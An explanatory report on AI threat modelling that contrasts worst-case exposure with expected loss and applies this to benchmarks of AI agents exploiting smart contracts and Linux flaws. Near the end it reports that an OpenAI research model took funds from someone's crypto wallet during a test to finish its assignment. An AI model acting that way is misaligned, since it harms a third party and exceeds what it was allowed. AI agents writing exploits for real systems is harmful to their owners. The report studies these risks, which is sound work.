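# Worst-case exposure and expected loss in AI threat modelling

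## What worst-case exposure and expected loss measure

Threat modelling means working out who might attack something, how they might do it and what harm would follow. Companies, governments and researchers now do this for artificial intelligence, mostly to judge whether a given AI system would help people commit cybercrime or build biological weapons. Their findings often reach the public as a single number of dollars or deaths. That number may be a worst-case exposure, which is the most that could be lost if an attack fully succeeded, regardless of how likely that is. Or it may be an expected loss, which is the average loss over a stated period, calculated by weighting each possible loss by its probability.

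A hypothetical warehouse holds $10 million of goods. Somebody tries to break in about once in 20 years, one attempt in five succeeds, and a successful thief takes a tenth of the stock. The worst-case exposure is $10 million. The expected loss is 0.05 attempts a year, times 0.2, times $1 million, which comes to $10,000 a year. Both numbers are correct, but they differ by a factor of a thousand and have different units, since exposure is a sum of money and expected loss is a sum of money per year.

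### Two formulas for one calculation

Researchers do the same sum for AI misuse, meaning harm that a person causes with an AI system's help. For each route an attack could take, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × success probability × harm per success

and then add up the routes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three terms but split the first into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. The split is useful because an AI system could draw in people who would never have tried, or let the existing attackers try more often, and these call for different evidence. The success probability has to cover everything between the first attempt and the harm, and combining those steps has rules of its own.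 Harm per success is itself an average: some thieves bring a van and some bring a rucksack.

The terms "exposure" and "expected loss" are at home in bank lending. The formula in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) is

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the share of borrowers with a given credit rating who fail to repay within a year. Exposure at default is an estimate of what a borrower would owe at default, including credit the borrower has not yet drawn but probably would by then. Loss given default is the percentage of that debt the bank would still lose after recovering what it could, for instance by selling collateral. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* chapter, in the version effective from 2022, also requires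 banks to multiply these three quantities.

The warehouse fits this formula too. A successful break-in has a 1% chance of happening in any year and takes 10% of the $10 million stock, so the expected loss is again $10,000 a year. The bank's formula multiplies the exposure by the probability of a loss and the fraction lost, while the misuse formula has no separate term for exposure because harm per success already equals the exposure times the fraction lost. The Basel Committee also considered having banks plan for the worst imaginable case, a year in which they lose their entire loan portfolio. It called this "highly unlikely" and said that holding capital against it would be economically inefficient.

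### Other meanings of "exposure"

Neighbouring fields use "exposure" differently, and readers of AI risk assessments will encounter most of these uses. In disaster research, it means the people, housing and other assets in places where a hazard could strike, as defined in *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). PreventionWeb's *Exposure* page gives the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. This meaning is similar to the one used here, since it covers what could be harmed and leaves the likelihood to the other factors.

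Computer security uses "exposure" in senses further from the one in this report. In the terminology of CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, an exposure is a state of a computer system that is not a universal vulnerability but still helps an attacker, for example by letting the attacker hide. The IADC Lexicon's *Exposure* entry quotes two more definitions: the extent to which an organisation is subject to an event, and the condition of being unprotected. Anterola and colleagues use "exposure scalar" for a multiplier that represents how much AI-enabled harm rises or falls with the way a developer releases a model. So "high exposure" in a security document may well mean that something is poorly protected, whereas in this report exposure always means the value of what could be lost.

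### Conditional figures

Several other accurate figures for the warehouse fall between $10,000 and $10 million. Most are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true.

| Statement about the warehouse | Amount | What has to be true first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief who takes everything costs the owner | $10 million | An attempt succeeds and the thief empties the building |
| A successful break-in costs, on average | $1 million | An attempt succeeds |
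| An attempted break-in costs, on average | $200,000 | Somebody makes an attempt |
| The warehouse loses, on average | $10,000 a year | Nothing further |

The $200,000 figure is the easiest to misread. It already includes a probability, so it looks like a finished estimate, but it leaves out how often attempts occur.

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, usually under controlled conditions, and their results are conditional in the same way. When a system completes a task in a test, the result shows that somebody could use it for that task if they wanted to and if real conditions were like those of the test. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the primary gap in the evidence. Evaluations in this area mostly examine one tool at a time, while a real project might combine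 several, and it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

AI developers nevertheless tend to write their safety rules in terms of capability. A typical company's threshold is a level of model performance that triggers extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, which set limits by severity and likelihood together. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, meaning who the potential attackers are and what they are trying to do. In the warehouse example, such a threshold measures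 how good the crowbars are, which affects the probability that a burglary succeeds, but not how many burglars there are.

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Suppose a new tool doubles a burglar's chance of getting in, from one in five to two in five. Burglars still make one attempt every 20 years, and a successful one still takes a tenth of the goods. The expected loss rises from $10,000 to $20,000 a year, while the worst-case exposure stays at $10 million.

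In AI threat modelling, a scenario is a specified combination of attacker, target, kind of attack and kind of harm. The baseline is the risk in that scenario without the AI system under assessment, here $10,000 a year. Uplift is how much the system improves the attacker's performance compared with other available tools, here 20 percentage points of success probability. Marginal risk is the expected loss with the system minus the baseline, here another $10,000 a year. An AI system could also raise the number of attempts or the harm per success, and either would increase the marginal risk. None of these changes affects the exposure, which depends on what the target holds. A tool that let the attacker reach a second warehouse would add exposure, but that would be a new scenario with its own baseline.

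Published papers differ on which baseline to subtract. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, compared with a world with no significant use of AI. Full use by every attacker is a strong assumption, so the result is also conditional to some degree. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list other baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

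The choice of baseline can change the marginal risk a great deal. Suppose a second burglary tool raises the probability of success from 40% to 44%, which brings expected loss to $22,000 a year. The second tool's marginal risk is $12,000 measured against a world with neither tool, but $2,000 measured against a world that already has the first. A marginal risk is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without a named baseline. A long series of tools could also each seem acceptable against the second baseline while the total risk keeps rising until every break-in succeeds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises this concern in a review of developers' safety policies, which it found inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

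The increase in risk also needs to be stated as an amount, not just a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a tool that doubles the risk of burglary adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss for the warehouse, but might add only $10 a year for a garden shed.

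### What an average hides

Expected loss also has a weakness. Suppose three warehouses each hold $10 million of goods. Staff at the first steal $10,000 of stock every year. The second is the warehouse from the start of this section, before anyone sold burglary tools. The third is very hard to break into, but each year there is a one in a thousand chance that a gang gets in and empties it.

| Warehouse | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing more than $50,000 in a year | Chance of losing more than $5 million in a year |
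| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady pilfering | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional break-in | $10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Rare clear-out | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three have the same exposure and the same expected loss, but their worst years cost $10,000, $1 million and $10 million. The last two columns distinguish them by showing exceedance probabilities, the chance that losses in a stated period go above a stated amount.

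Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common practice of defining risk as probability times consequence. The product treats a rare, severe scenario as equal to a frequent, mild one, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". Their own definition keeps the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. They call the list without its probabilities a hazard. They also draw the full list as a curve showing the chance of at least each amount of damage. Expected loss is the mean of the distribution this curve describes, and worst-case exposure is the maximum damage, at the curve's far right. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of curves rather than a single one, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

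Insurers routinely work with such curves. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society's E-Forum, gives a small example with five grades of hurricane. The worst has a 0.3% chance of striking in a year and would cost 15 million; the second mildest has a 3% chance and would cost 3 million. The average annual loss over all five grades is 278,000. The milder storm contributes 90,000 of this and the worst storm only 45,000, so an insurer that looked only at averages would give more weight to the milder storm, even if a loss of 15 million would ruin the company. An exceedance curve shows the larger loss separately, by giving the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. That chance is 4.9% for 3 million, or about once in 20 years, and 0.3% for 15 million, or about once in 333 years.

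Banks treat expected loss as a running cost and cover it through pricing and provisions. For unusually large losses, regulators choose a small probability, estimate the loss that a bank has only that probability of exceeding, and set the bank's required capital accordingly. Murray and colleagues want AI risk models to produce similar estimates, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage.

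### Where the mistake lies

The warehouse does hold $10 million of goods, so the worst-case figure is accurate, and an insurer who asks how large a claim could get should be given it. Using it in an argument that depends on the expected loss is a mistake.

Suppose a security firm offers the owner a guard who would stop every break-in, for $50,000 a year. That is a small fraction of the $10 million worst case, but five times the $10,000 average annual loss the guard would prevent. An owner whom a single total loss would bankrupt may still have good reason to pay, but that argument has to include how likely such a loss is. Claims about the risk from the burglary tool need the likelihood too. "Thieves with this tool could take $10 million" is true, but thieves could already take that much without it, so the claim is no evidence that the tool has made anything worse.

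Kaplan and Garrick argued in 1981 that when data are insufficient, there is nothing to use but probability, by which they mean a degree of belief rather than a frequency counted from repeated events. People who publish a worst case without a probability often say that nobody knows the probability. This is a fair complaint for AI misuse, since Murray and colleagues note how few data there are on realised harms that can be linked directly to AI systems. But leaving the probability out still involves a judgement about it. Someone who weighs a $10 million loss against a guard's yearly wage has implicitly assumed that thieves will empty the warehouse every year.

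## How to tell that a risk claim leaves out the chance of success

Suppose a security firm tests an electronic lock opener on 50 warehouses in one city and opens 30 of them. Those 30 warehouses hold $300 million of goods, so a newspaper reports that the device "puts $300 million at risk". That figure is a worst-case exposure, and a reader can ask seven questions to see how it differs from an expected loss.

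1. *What must already be true for the number to hold?* Write "given that" after the figure and keep adding conditions until the sentence is true. Thieves would take $300 million given that they try all 30 warehouses, that no guard or alarm stops them, and that they carry everything away.
2. *How did the authors choose the targets?* The firm picked these 50 warehouses because they still have an old type of lock. The other 450 in the city have newer ones. The device opened 60% of the old locks, but if it fails on the new ones it opens only 6% of the city's warehouses.
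3. *Is the figure a best result over many tries, a sum or an average?* The testers tried each door up to 20 times and counted it as open if any try worked. A device that works on 4.5% of tries would score about 60% this way. The $300 million is a sum over 30 buildings, which hold $10 million each on average.
4. *Over what period?* "Burglars will use this device to rob 20 warehouses" could mean 20 this year, or two a year for the ten years before the old locks wear out.
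5. *Compared with what baseline?* A crowbar opens 25 of the same 50 doors, so the uplift from the device is five doors, or 10 percentage points.
6. *Who would attempt it, and how often?* Only a trained locksmith can work the device. If two gangs in the city have one, and each gang tries three burglaries a year, there are six attempts a year.
7. *What would defenders do meanwhile?* Owners who hear about the test may change their locks. If 40 of the 50 do so within a month, ten weak doors remain, though the gangs may then concentrate on those ten.

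The firm's report should contain the answers to the first five questions. The last two are about burglars and owners who took no part in the test, so those answers have to come from elsewhere, such as police records.

Whether a best-of-20 score misleads depends on the attacker. A burglar who can try 20 times has a 60% chance of getting in, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm has a 4.5% chance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research should concentrate on worst-case results, because averages hide rare failures and some of the danger comes from deliberate adversaries. But it also calls for limits on the probability of the worst outcomes as well as their size. A best-of-many score can't help set a limit on probability unless the number of tries is reported with it.

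### Forms the omission takes

| Form | What the study found | What the claim becomes | Question that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value held reported as the loss | The 30 warehouses hold $300 million | The device will cost the city $300 million | 1 |
| Weak targets read as any target | The device opens 60% of old locks | The device opens 60% of warehouses | 2 |
| One step read as a whole attack | The door opened | The burglary succeeded | 1 |
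| "Could" turned into "would" | A gang could empty a warehouse in a night | Gangs will empty warehouses | 6 |
| Ranking by severity alone | A clear-out costs more than a day's pilfering | Clear-outs are the city's worst theft problem | 4 and 6 |

A risk estimate can be far too high if it treats the chance of completing one step as the chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose a thief has a 60% chance of opening a door, and must then avoid the guard, load a van and get away. If each of these later steps has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing the burglary is only 7.5%. Similarly, further steps must succeed between an AI system finding a software flaw and someone stealing money, or between an AI system answering a biology question and someone dying.

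Severity can be a good reason to study a risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concentrates on loss of human control over AI because the harm could extend to human extinction, and it acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary. It also distinguishes likelihood from severity, and points out that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is bad enough. Comparing risks in this way means multiplying the probability of each by its severity, so both are needed. A list that ranks loss of control above fraud because extinction is worse than losing money leaves out how likely each is.

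*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a ranking exercise that did collect probabilities. It used expert elicitation, a structured way of gathering estimates from specialists, and 272 of them took part. For each risk, they spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. The questions above still apply, because the figures cover five years and assume that nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards. They also record what experts believe, which may differ from how often such outcomes would happen.

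### Treating the unlikely as impossible

The same questions apply to claims that understate risk. Suppose gangs have tried the lock opener ten times and failed every time, and the owners conclude that it doesn't work. A device with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row in about one of every 20 such runs, so the lock opener could still be fairly dangerous. The record also covers only the gangs that tried, with the version of the device they had. A claim that "it has never happened" should state the period and the number of attempts, as should a claim of "$300 million at risk".

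In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) uses the title phrase for both mistakes. People focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to its likelihood, but they may also treat some real risks as nonexistent. They tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe". In insurance experiments, people would pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some probability threshold, and far more than the expected loss to cover one above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

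An individual might reasonably treat a very small risk as zero, such as Sunstein's example of 1 in 500,000. A regulator can't, because if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will come to harm.

### Why the omission persuades

Sunstein's explanation is that people who vividly picture a disaster stop considering how improbable it is. To test this, he asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, and two read that it was 1 in 100,000. At each risk level, one group read a plain description and the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The students chose from seven amounts, ranging from $0 to "$800 or more".

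| Risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Standard theory predicts that people will pay at least ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. Across both descriptions, the mean payment only roughly doubled, from $103.57 to $220.73. This supports the claim that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. Part of the result may come from the design, because each student saw only one probability. The payment options may also have contributed, because anyone willing to pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not have chosen ten times that amount for the larger one. But Sunstein also cites studies in which people saw several probabilities side by side and still responded weakly.

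The evidence on emotion is weaker. As Sunstein expected, the tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by less with the gruesome description (81%) than with the plain one (173%). But the difference between the increases was not statistically significant, and he called the result "not conclusive".

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports an experiment in which the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. The payments were hypothetical, but the probability affected them much less for the shock than for the penalty.

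A companion experiment from the same paper has since failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss; when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, and the kiss was chosen by 51% when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny effect in the opposite direction. They did not retest the shock experiment, which is the closest to the subject of frightening risks. The entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to replicate either experiment.

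*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better support. Participants first stated how much they would pay to avoid various medical side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some probability of a side effect, and between matching pairs of gambles in which they risked losing the amount they had stated instead. A person who weighs outcomes by probability should choose the same way in both versions, but in the first study, with 40 students, choices flipped 46% of the time. A decision rule based only on the worst outcome, ignoring its probability, best fitted the choices of 5% of participants when money was at stake and 45% when side effects were. In a later study with 96 students, the shares were 21% and 76%.

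In that later study, participants had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. For side effects, they opened the probability boxes only slightly less often than the outcome boxes (4.0 clicks per choice against 4.5), so they were evidently still looking at probabilities. Pachur and colleagues also fitted a model in which people distort probabilities without discarding them, and it explained the side-effect choices about as well as the worst-outcome rule did. "Neglect" may therefore be too strong a word, but people probably do give probability less weight when the outcome upsets them.

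Officials also favour the worst case because the public will blame them if it happens. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 60 students how the US government should set its anti-terrorism budget. Most (55%) wanted to balance likelihood against consequences, and only 17% chose severity alone. In a separate study, 111 students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various attacks and, later in the session, how likely each attack was. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated. Telling people the likelihood beforehand changed their budget priorities, but telling them afterwards that an attack had been improbable did not reduce the blame. An official who follows the expected loss, as the public says it wants, may therefore still be blamed for an improbable attack and lose their job.

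### Schneier's argument against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that this considers only half of the cost-benefit equation and requires anyone proposing an action to prove that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can do. He also argues that it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. He calls the result "possibilistic thinking", in which speculation about what can go wrong replaces estimates of what is likely to.

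His remaining objection is that a worst case can support any position or its opposite, and this is probably the most useful one to someone judging a risk claim. A nuclear plant could melt down, but a country that doesn't build one could run out of power and collapse. Planes that fly near volcanic ash could crash, but if they stay on the ground, transplant organs could arrive too late. A reader can test a claim by constructing the worst case for the opposite decision. If it sounds about as bad, the choice has to depend on how likely each outcome is.

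Schneier puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change from the status quo. This rule is harder to apply to a new AI system, because the developer who wants to release it and the government that wants to restrict releases are both proposing changes. Schneier argues from examples and gives no measurements, so his essay shows how worst-case reasoning goes wrong but not how often. His complaint that such reasoning gives rare events more credence than they deserve doesn't justify giving them no credence at all.

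### What the authors wrote and what others made of it

Work on probability neglect has itself lost caveats when retold. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) describe an arsenic experiment of the same design and report in the abstract that payments to avoid the vividly described cancer "did not vary" with a tenfold difference in risk. In Sunstein's 2002 table, the medians for that cancer are identical, but the mean rises from $132.95 to $241.30. Sunstein cautioned there against relying too much on the medians, because the only options students had between $25 and $200 were $50 and $100.

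Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011), a magazine item about the Sunstein and Zeckhauser article, said that students would pay "four times more" to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after an emotional story. The 2002 medians for that risk, $25 and $100, do differ by a factor of four, but the means differ by a factor of less than two. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, a 2021 paper, states that empirical evidence "has confirmed" that people ignore probability when outcomes carry strong emotion. It gives Rottenstreich and Hsee as its example, but the passage does not mention the failed replication three years earlier.

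These examples can't show how common the problem is, but they show where to look for it. Magazine readers who checked the 2002 paper would have found the caution about medians a few lines below the table. Authors sometimes shorten their own findings too, as in the 2011 abstract, so it is safer to check a number against the methods and results than against the summary. If a newspaper drops conditions stated in the original, the newspaper is at fault, and the original number is still usable as a conditional figure.

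## Cyber claims stated as money or software flaws within reach

Blockchains are one of the few places where researchers can directly put a price on a software flaw. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, such as Ethereum, and holds cryptocurrency, often as part of a lending or trading service. Its code is usually public and no employee has to approve a payment, so anyone who finds the right flaw can take the money at once. Researchers can copy a blockchain into a simulator, let an AI agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) attack the copy, and add up what it would have stolen. How close that total is to an expected loss depends mostly on how they chose the contracts.

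### Two results from SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of this kind that they built in fellowship programmes at Anthropic and at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models each had eight tries at every contract. Together they produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take the money) for 207 contracts, and the simulated thefts totalled $550.1 million.

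The second test used 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one try at every contract. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476 in fees.

| | Contracts already robbed | Contracts with no known flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts tested | 405 | 2,849 |
| Models | 10 | 2 |
| Tries per model at each contract | 8 | 1 |
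| Contracts exploited | 207 (51%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Simulated takings | $550.1 million | $3,694 |
| Takings per contract tested | about $1.36 million | about $1.30 |

The takings per contract differ by a factor of about a million because the agents succeeded about 730 times as often in the first group, and each success was worth about 1,400 times as much ($2.7 million on average, against $1,847).

The success rates differ mainly because every contract in the first group had an exploitable flaw, while most in the second probably had none. But the first group was also tested with more models and more attempts, and some models' training data may have included accounts of the earlier thefts. The thefts differ in size because the second group consisted of tokens launched on one blockchain in the previous six months, some with as little as $1,000 available for trading, while one contract in the first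 group had lost $104 million. The second group isn't typical of all contracts. About 9.4 million contracts appeared on that blockchain in those six months, but only 73,542 were tokens of the standard type, and the filters for recent trading, published code and available money reduced these to 2,849.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, that nobody can work out an attacker's profit from the $550.1 million because they chose contracts "known to be vulnerable". They ran the second test partly to get round this, and it comes much closer to an expected value because it counts the 2,847 failures along with the two successes. GPT-5's scans cost an average of $1.22 each and brought in $1.30, a profit of 8 cents per contract or $218 overall.

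This figure is still conditional on somebody running the scan and nobody else reaching the flaws first. It is also fragile because it rests on only two thefts. The larger one would have brought in about $2,500 on the day of the test but nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take. At the June value, the profit would have been more than $16,000.

Both flaws were in live contracts, so the real losses are known. Xiao and colleagues could not reach either developer. While they were arranging with SEAL, a group that responds to cryptocurrency attacks, to rescue the money at risk in the first contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered all of it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, an attacker who had found it independently used it to take about $1,000. The total loss was about $1,000, against $3,694 in the simulation, and both outcomes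 depended on people the simulation left out.

### What "lower bound" refers to

To rule out memorised answers, Xiao and colleagues also report results for 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of them, for a maximum of $4.6 million, or about $135,000 per contract tested. The article calls this sum, not the $550.1 million, "a concrete lower bound for the economic harm these capabilities could enable".

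This is fair as a statement about exposure. The agents did write exploits that took this much in simulation, and testing more contracts, other kinds of software or better models could only raise the total. It would be wrong as a statement about expected loss, because an agent takes nothing unless someone directs it at a contract. It would also be wrong as a statement about marginal risk, because real thieves robbed all 34 contracts anyway. Those losses belong to the baseline, and an agent that got there first would mostly have changed who took the money.

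The word "could" keeps the sentence accurate. Elsewhere in the article, Xiao and colleagues write that tests on smart contracts give "a concrete lower bound on the economic impact" of the agents' wider cyber skills. "Impact" suggests actual losses, which a simulation can't establish.

The article also reports that takings on the 2025 contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year. During that year, the share of contracts that agents could exploit rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while takings rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Two contracts make up 92% of the $4.6 million, so the growth rate of takings probably depends heavily on when a model first exploited those two.

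Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the totals, and they expect the doubling to level off. They still prefer to measure money rather than success rates, because attackers care about money. One good example is a contract from which GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, which a success rate would count as a tie. But a total that depends on two contracts is hard to interpret unless the success rate is reported too.

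### Benchmark scores from 2026

EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm on 18 February 2026, tests agents on serious flaws in smart contracts that human auditors had found, mostly in public contests. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at exploiting them, at 71.0%. GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%. OpenAI cautions that many widely used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit. The agents also attacked a clean test blockchain, without the trading and balances of a real one.

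Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, cite a slightly different version of the results, in which the best agent exploited 72.2% of a curated subset. To test how well this carried over to real thefts, they collected 22 that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen them in training. They gave five agents a copy of each blockchain as it stood just before the theft, with no hints. In tests between 28 February and 8 March 2026, none of the 110 pairings of agent and theft produced a profit. When the task was only to find the flaw, the best agent found 65%.

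EVMbench's developers concluded that finding a flaw was the main difficulty and that exploiting it was comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues found the reverse. Their result of zero successes in 110 attempts is somewhat weaker evidence than 110 independent attempts would provide, because all five agents faced the same 22 thefts. If the agents tend to fail on the same ones, the sample is effectively 22, and a true success rate of 13% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Two of the three authors worked at BlockSec, a security firm that may have a commercial interest in showing that human auditors are still needed.

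Three months later, agents did much better on a test that gave them more help. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 past thefts and gave agents the type of flaw in each contract and the function containing it. Agents could check their exploits repeatedly for 30 minutes, and only the best attempt counted. Where developers allowed it, the models also ran with safety filters switched off, which an ordinary user can't do. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% and took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per theft.

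The 43.7% is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took, with each share capped at 100%, so it doesn't mean that the agent exploited 43.7% of the contracts. When the agents had to identify the type and location of the flaw themselves, the best one got both right in 37.5% of cases.

| Test | Date | Target | Help given | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCONE-bench, already robbed | December 2025 | 405 past thefts | The flawed contract | 207 exploited by ten models together |
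| SCONE-bench, no known flaw | October 2025 | 2,849 recent contracts | None | 2 exploited |
| EVMbench | February 2026 | Flaws from audits | A curated selection | 72.2% exploited |
| Peng and colleagues | March 2026 | 22 new thefts | The flawed contract, no hints | None exploited |
| CyberChainBench | June 2026 | 200 past thefts | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the original profit |

Between March and June, the models, the hints and the thefts all changed, so nobody can say how much of the rise from zero came from better models. Memorisation probably explains little of it. The third-best agent (Claude Opus 4.7) scored 38.8% on thefts from 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended, against 44.9% on older ones. All the scores in the table predate the models released in the second half of 2026, so they likely understate what agents can do now.

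The money totals are even less stable than the scores. GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 in CyberChainBench (43.3%) but took less than half as much money, $25.3 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than either, 36.6%, and took $44.7 million. An agent's total depends largely on whether it succeeds on the few contracts that held a lot of money. Dividing $57.4 million by the cost of the runs gives a return of about 120,000 to one, but no attacker can get that return, because attackers don't know in advance which contracts will be robbed.

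The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. These exploits give full control of a computer to someone who already has limited access to it, so an attacker would have to break in first. The count of 948 measures the system's capability, not the number of computers attacked.

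### Real thefts attributed to AI

The largest figure for actual losses comes from the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026), an entry from May, attributes over $1.1 billion of losses in a year to attackers with AI tools. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services built on smart contracts. A July entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), attributes a single theft of $4.7 million to such attackers. An AI system wrote both summaries, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views.

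Investigators are more cautious. In an article that the cryptocurrency exchange LCX republished in July 2026, Natalie Newson of the security firm CertiK says that proving AI's part in a theft "can be difficult". She looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. In the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 73 incidents in which the flawed code had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in the whole of 2025. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, told DL News that identical attempts on many contracts at once were "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance".

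Ordinary scripts could also produce that pattern, as Ajayi's wording allows. The rise in thefts from old contracts is better evidence, since AI agents make it easier to search through years of neglected code, but it doesn't show which thefts involved AI. Even if a thief were proven to have used AI, the uplift would be unknown, because the thief might have found the flaw without it. The $1.1 billion is therefore a poor estimate of marginal risk, which could be far smaller.

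Contract flaws may also be a shrinking part of the problem. In The Block's *'It's an unfair game'* (2026), CertiK reports that attackers increasingly target weaknesses in companies' operations and suppliers instead. SCONE-bench left out thefts that relied on stolen passwords or on tricking staff, so its results don't cover these attacks.

For a few incidents, the evidence that an AI system acted is much firmer. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) describes a report by OpenAI that one of its research models, during a test in June 2026, took funds from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet because it needed them to finish its assignment. Schenck calls the theft "minor". *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA flagged a flaw that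 AI agents had used to take full control of a system before a fix existed. These incidents show that the probability of success outside the laboratory is above zero, but they are too few to give a rate.

### A break-even analysis

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) does include a calculation weighted by likelihood. Gervais and Zhou built an agent called A1 and tested it on past thefts. Its simulated takings came to $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million, or 92%, came from a single contract. The weighted calculation estimates how valuable a flaw must be for the search to be profitable, counting the contracts in which the search finds nothing.

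They imagine an attacker and a defender who scan every new contract with the same tool. The attacker's average profit is

profit per scan = share of contracts with a usable flaw × chance of finding it first × value of the exploit − cost of the scan

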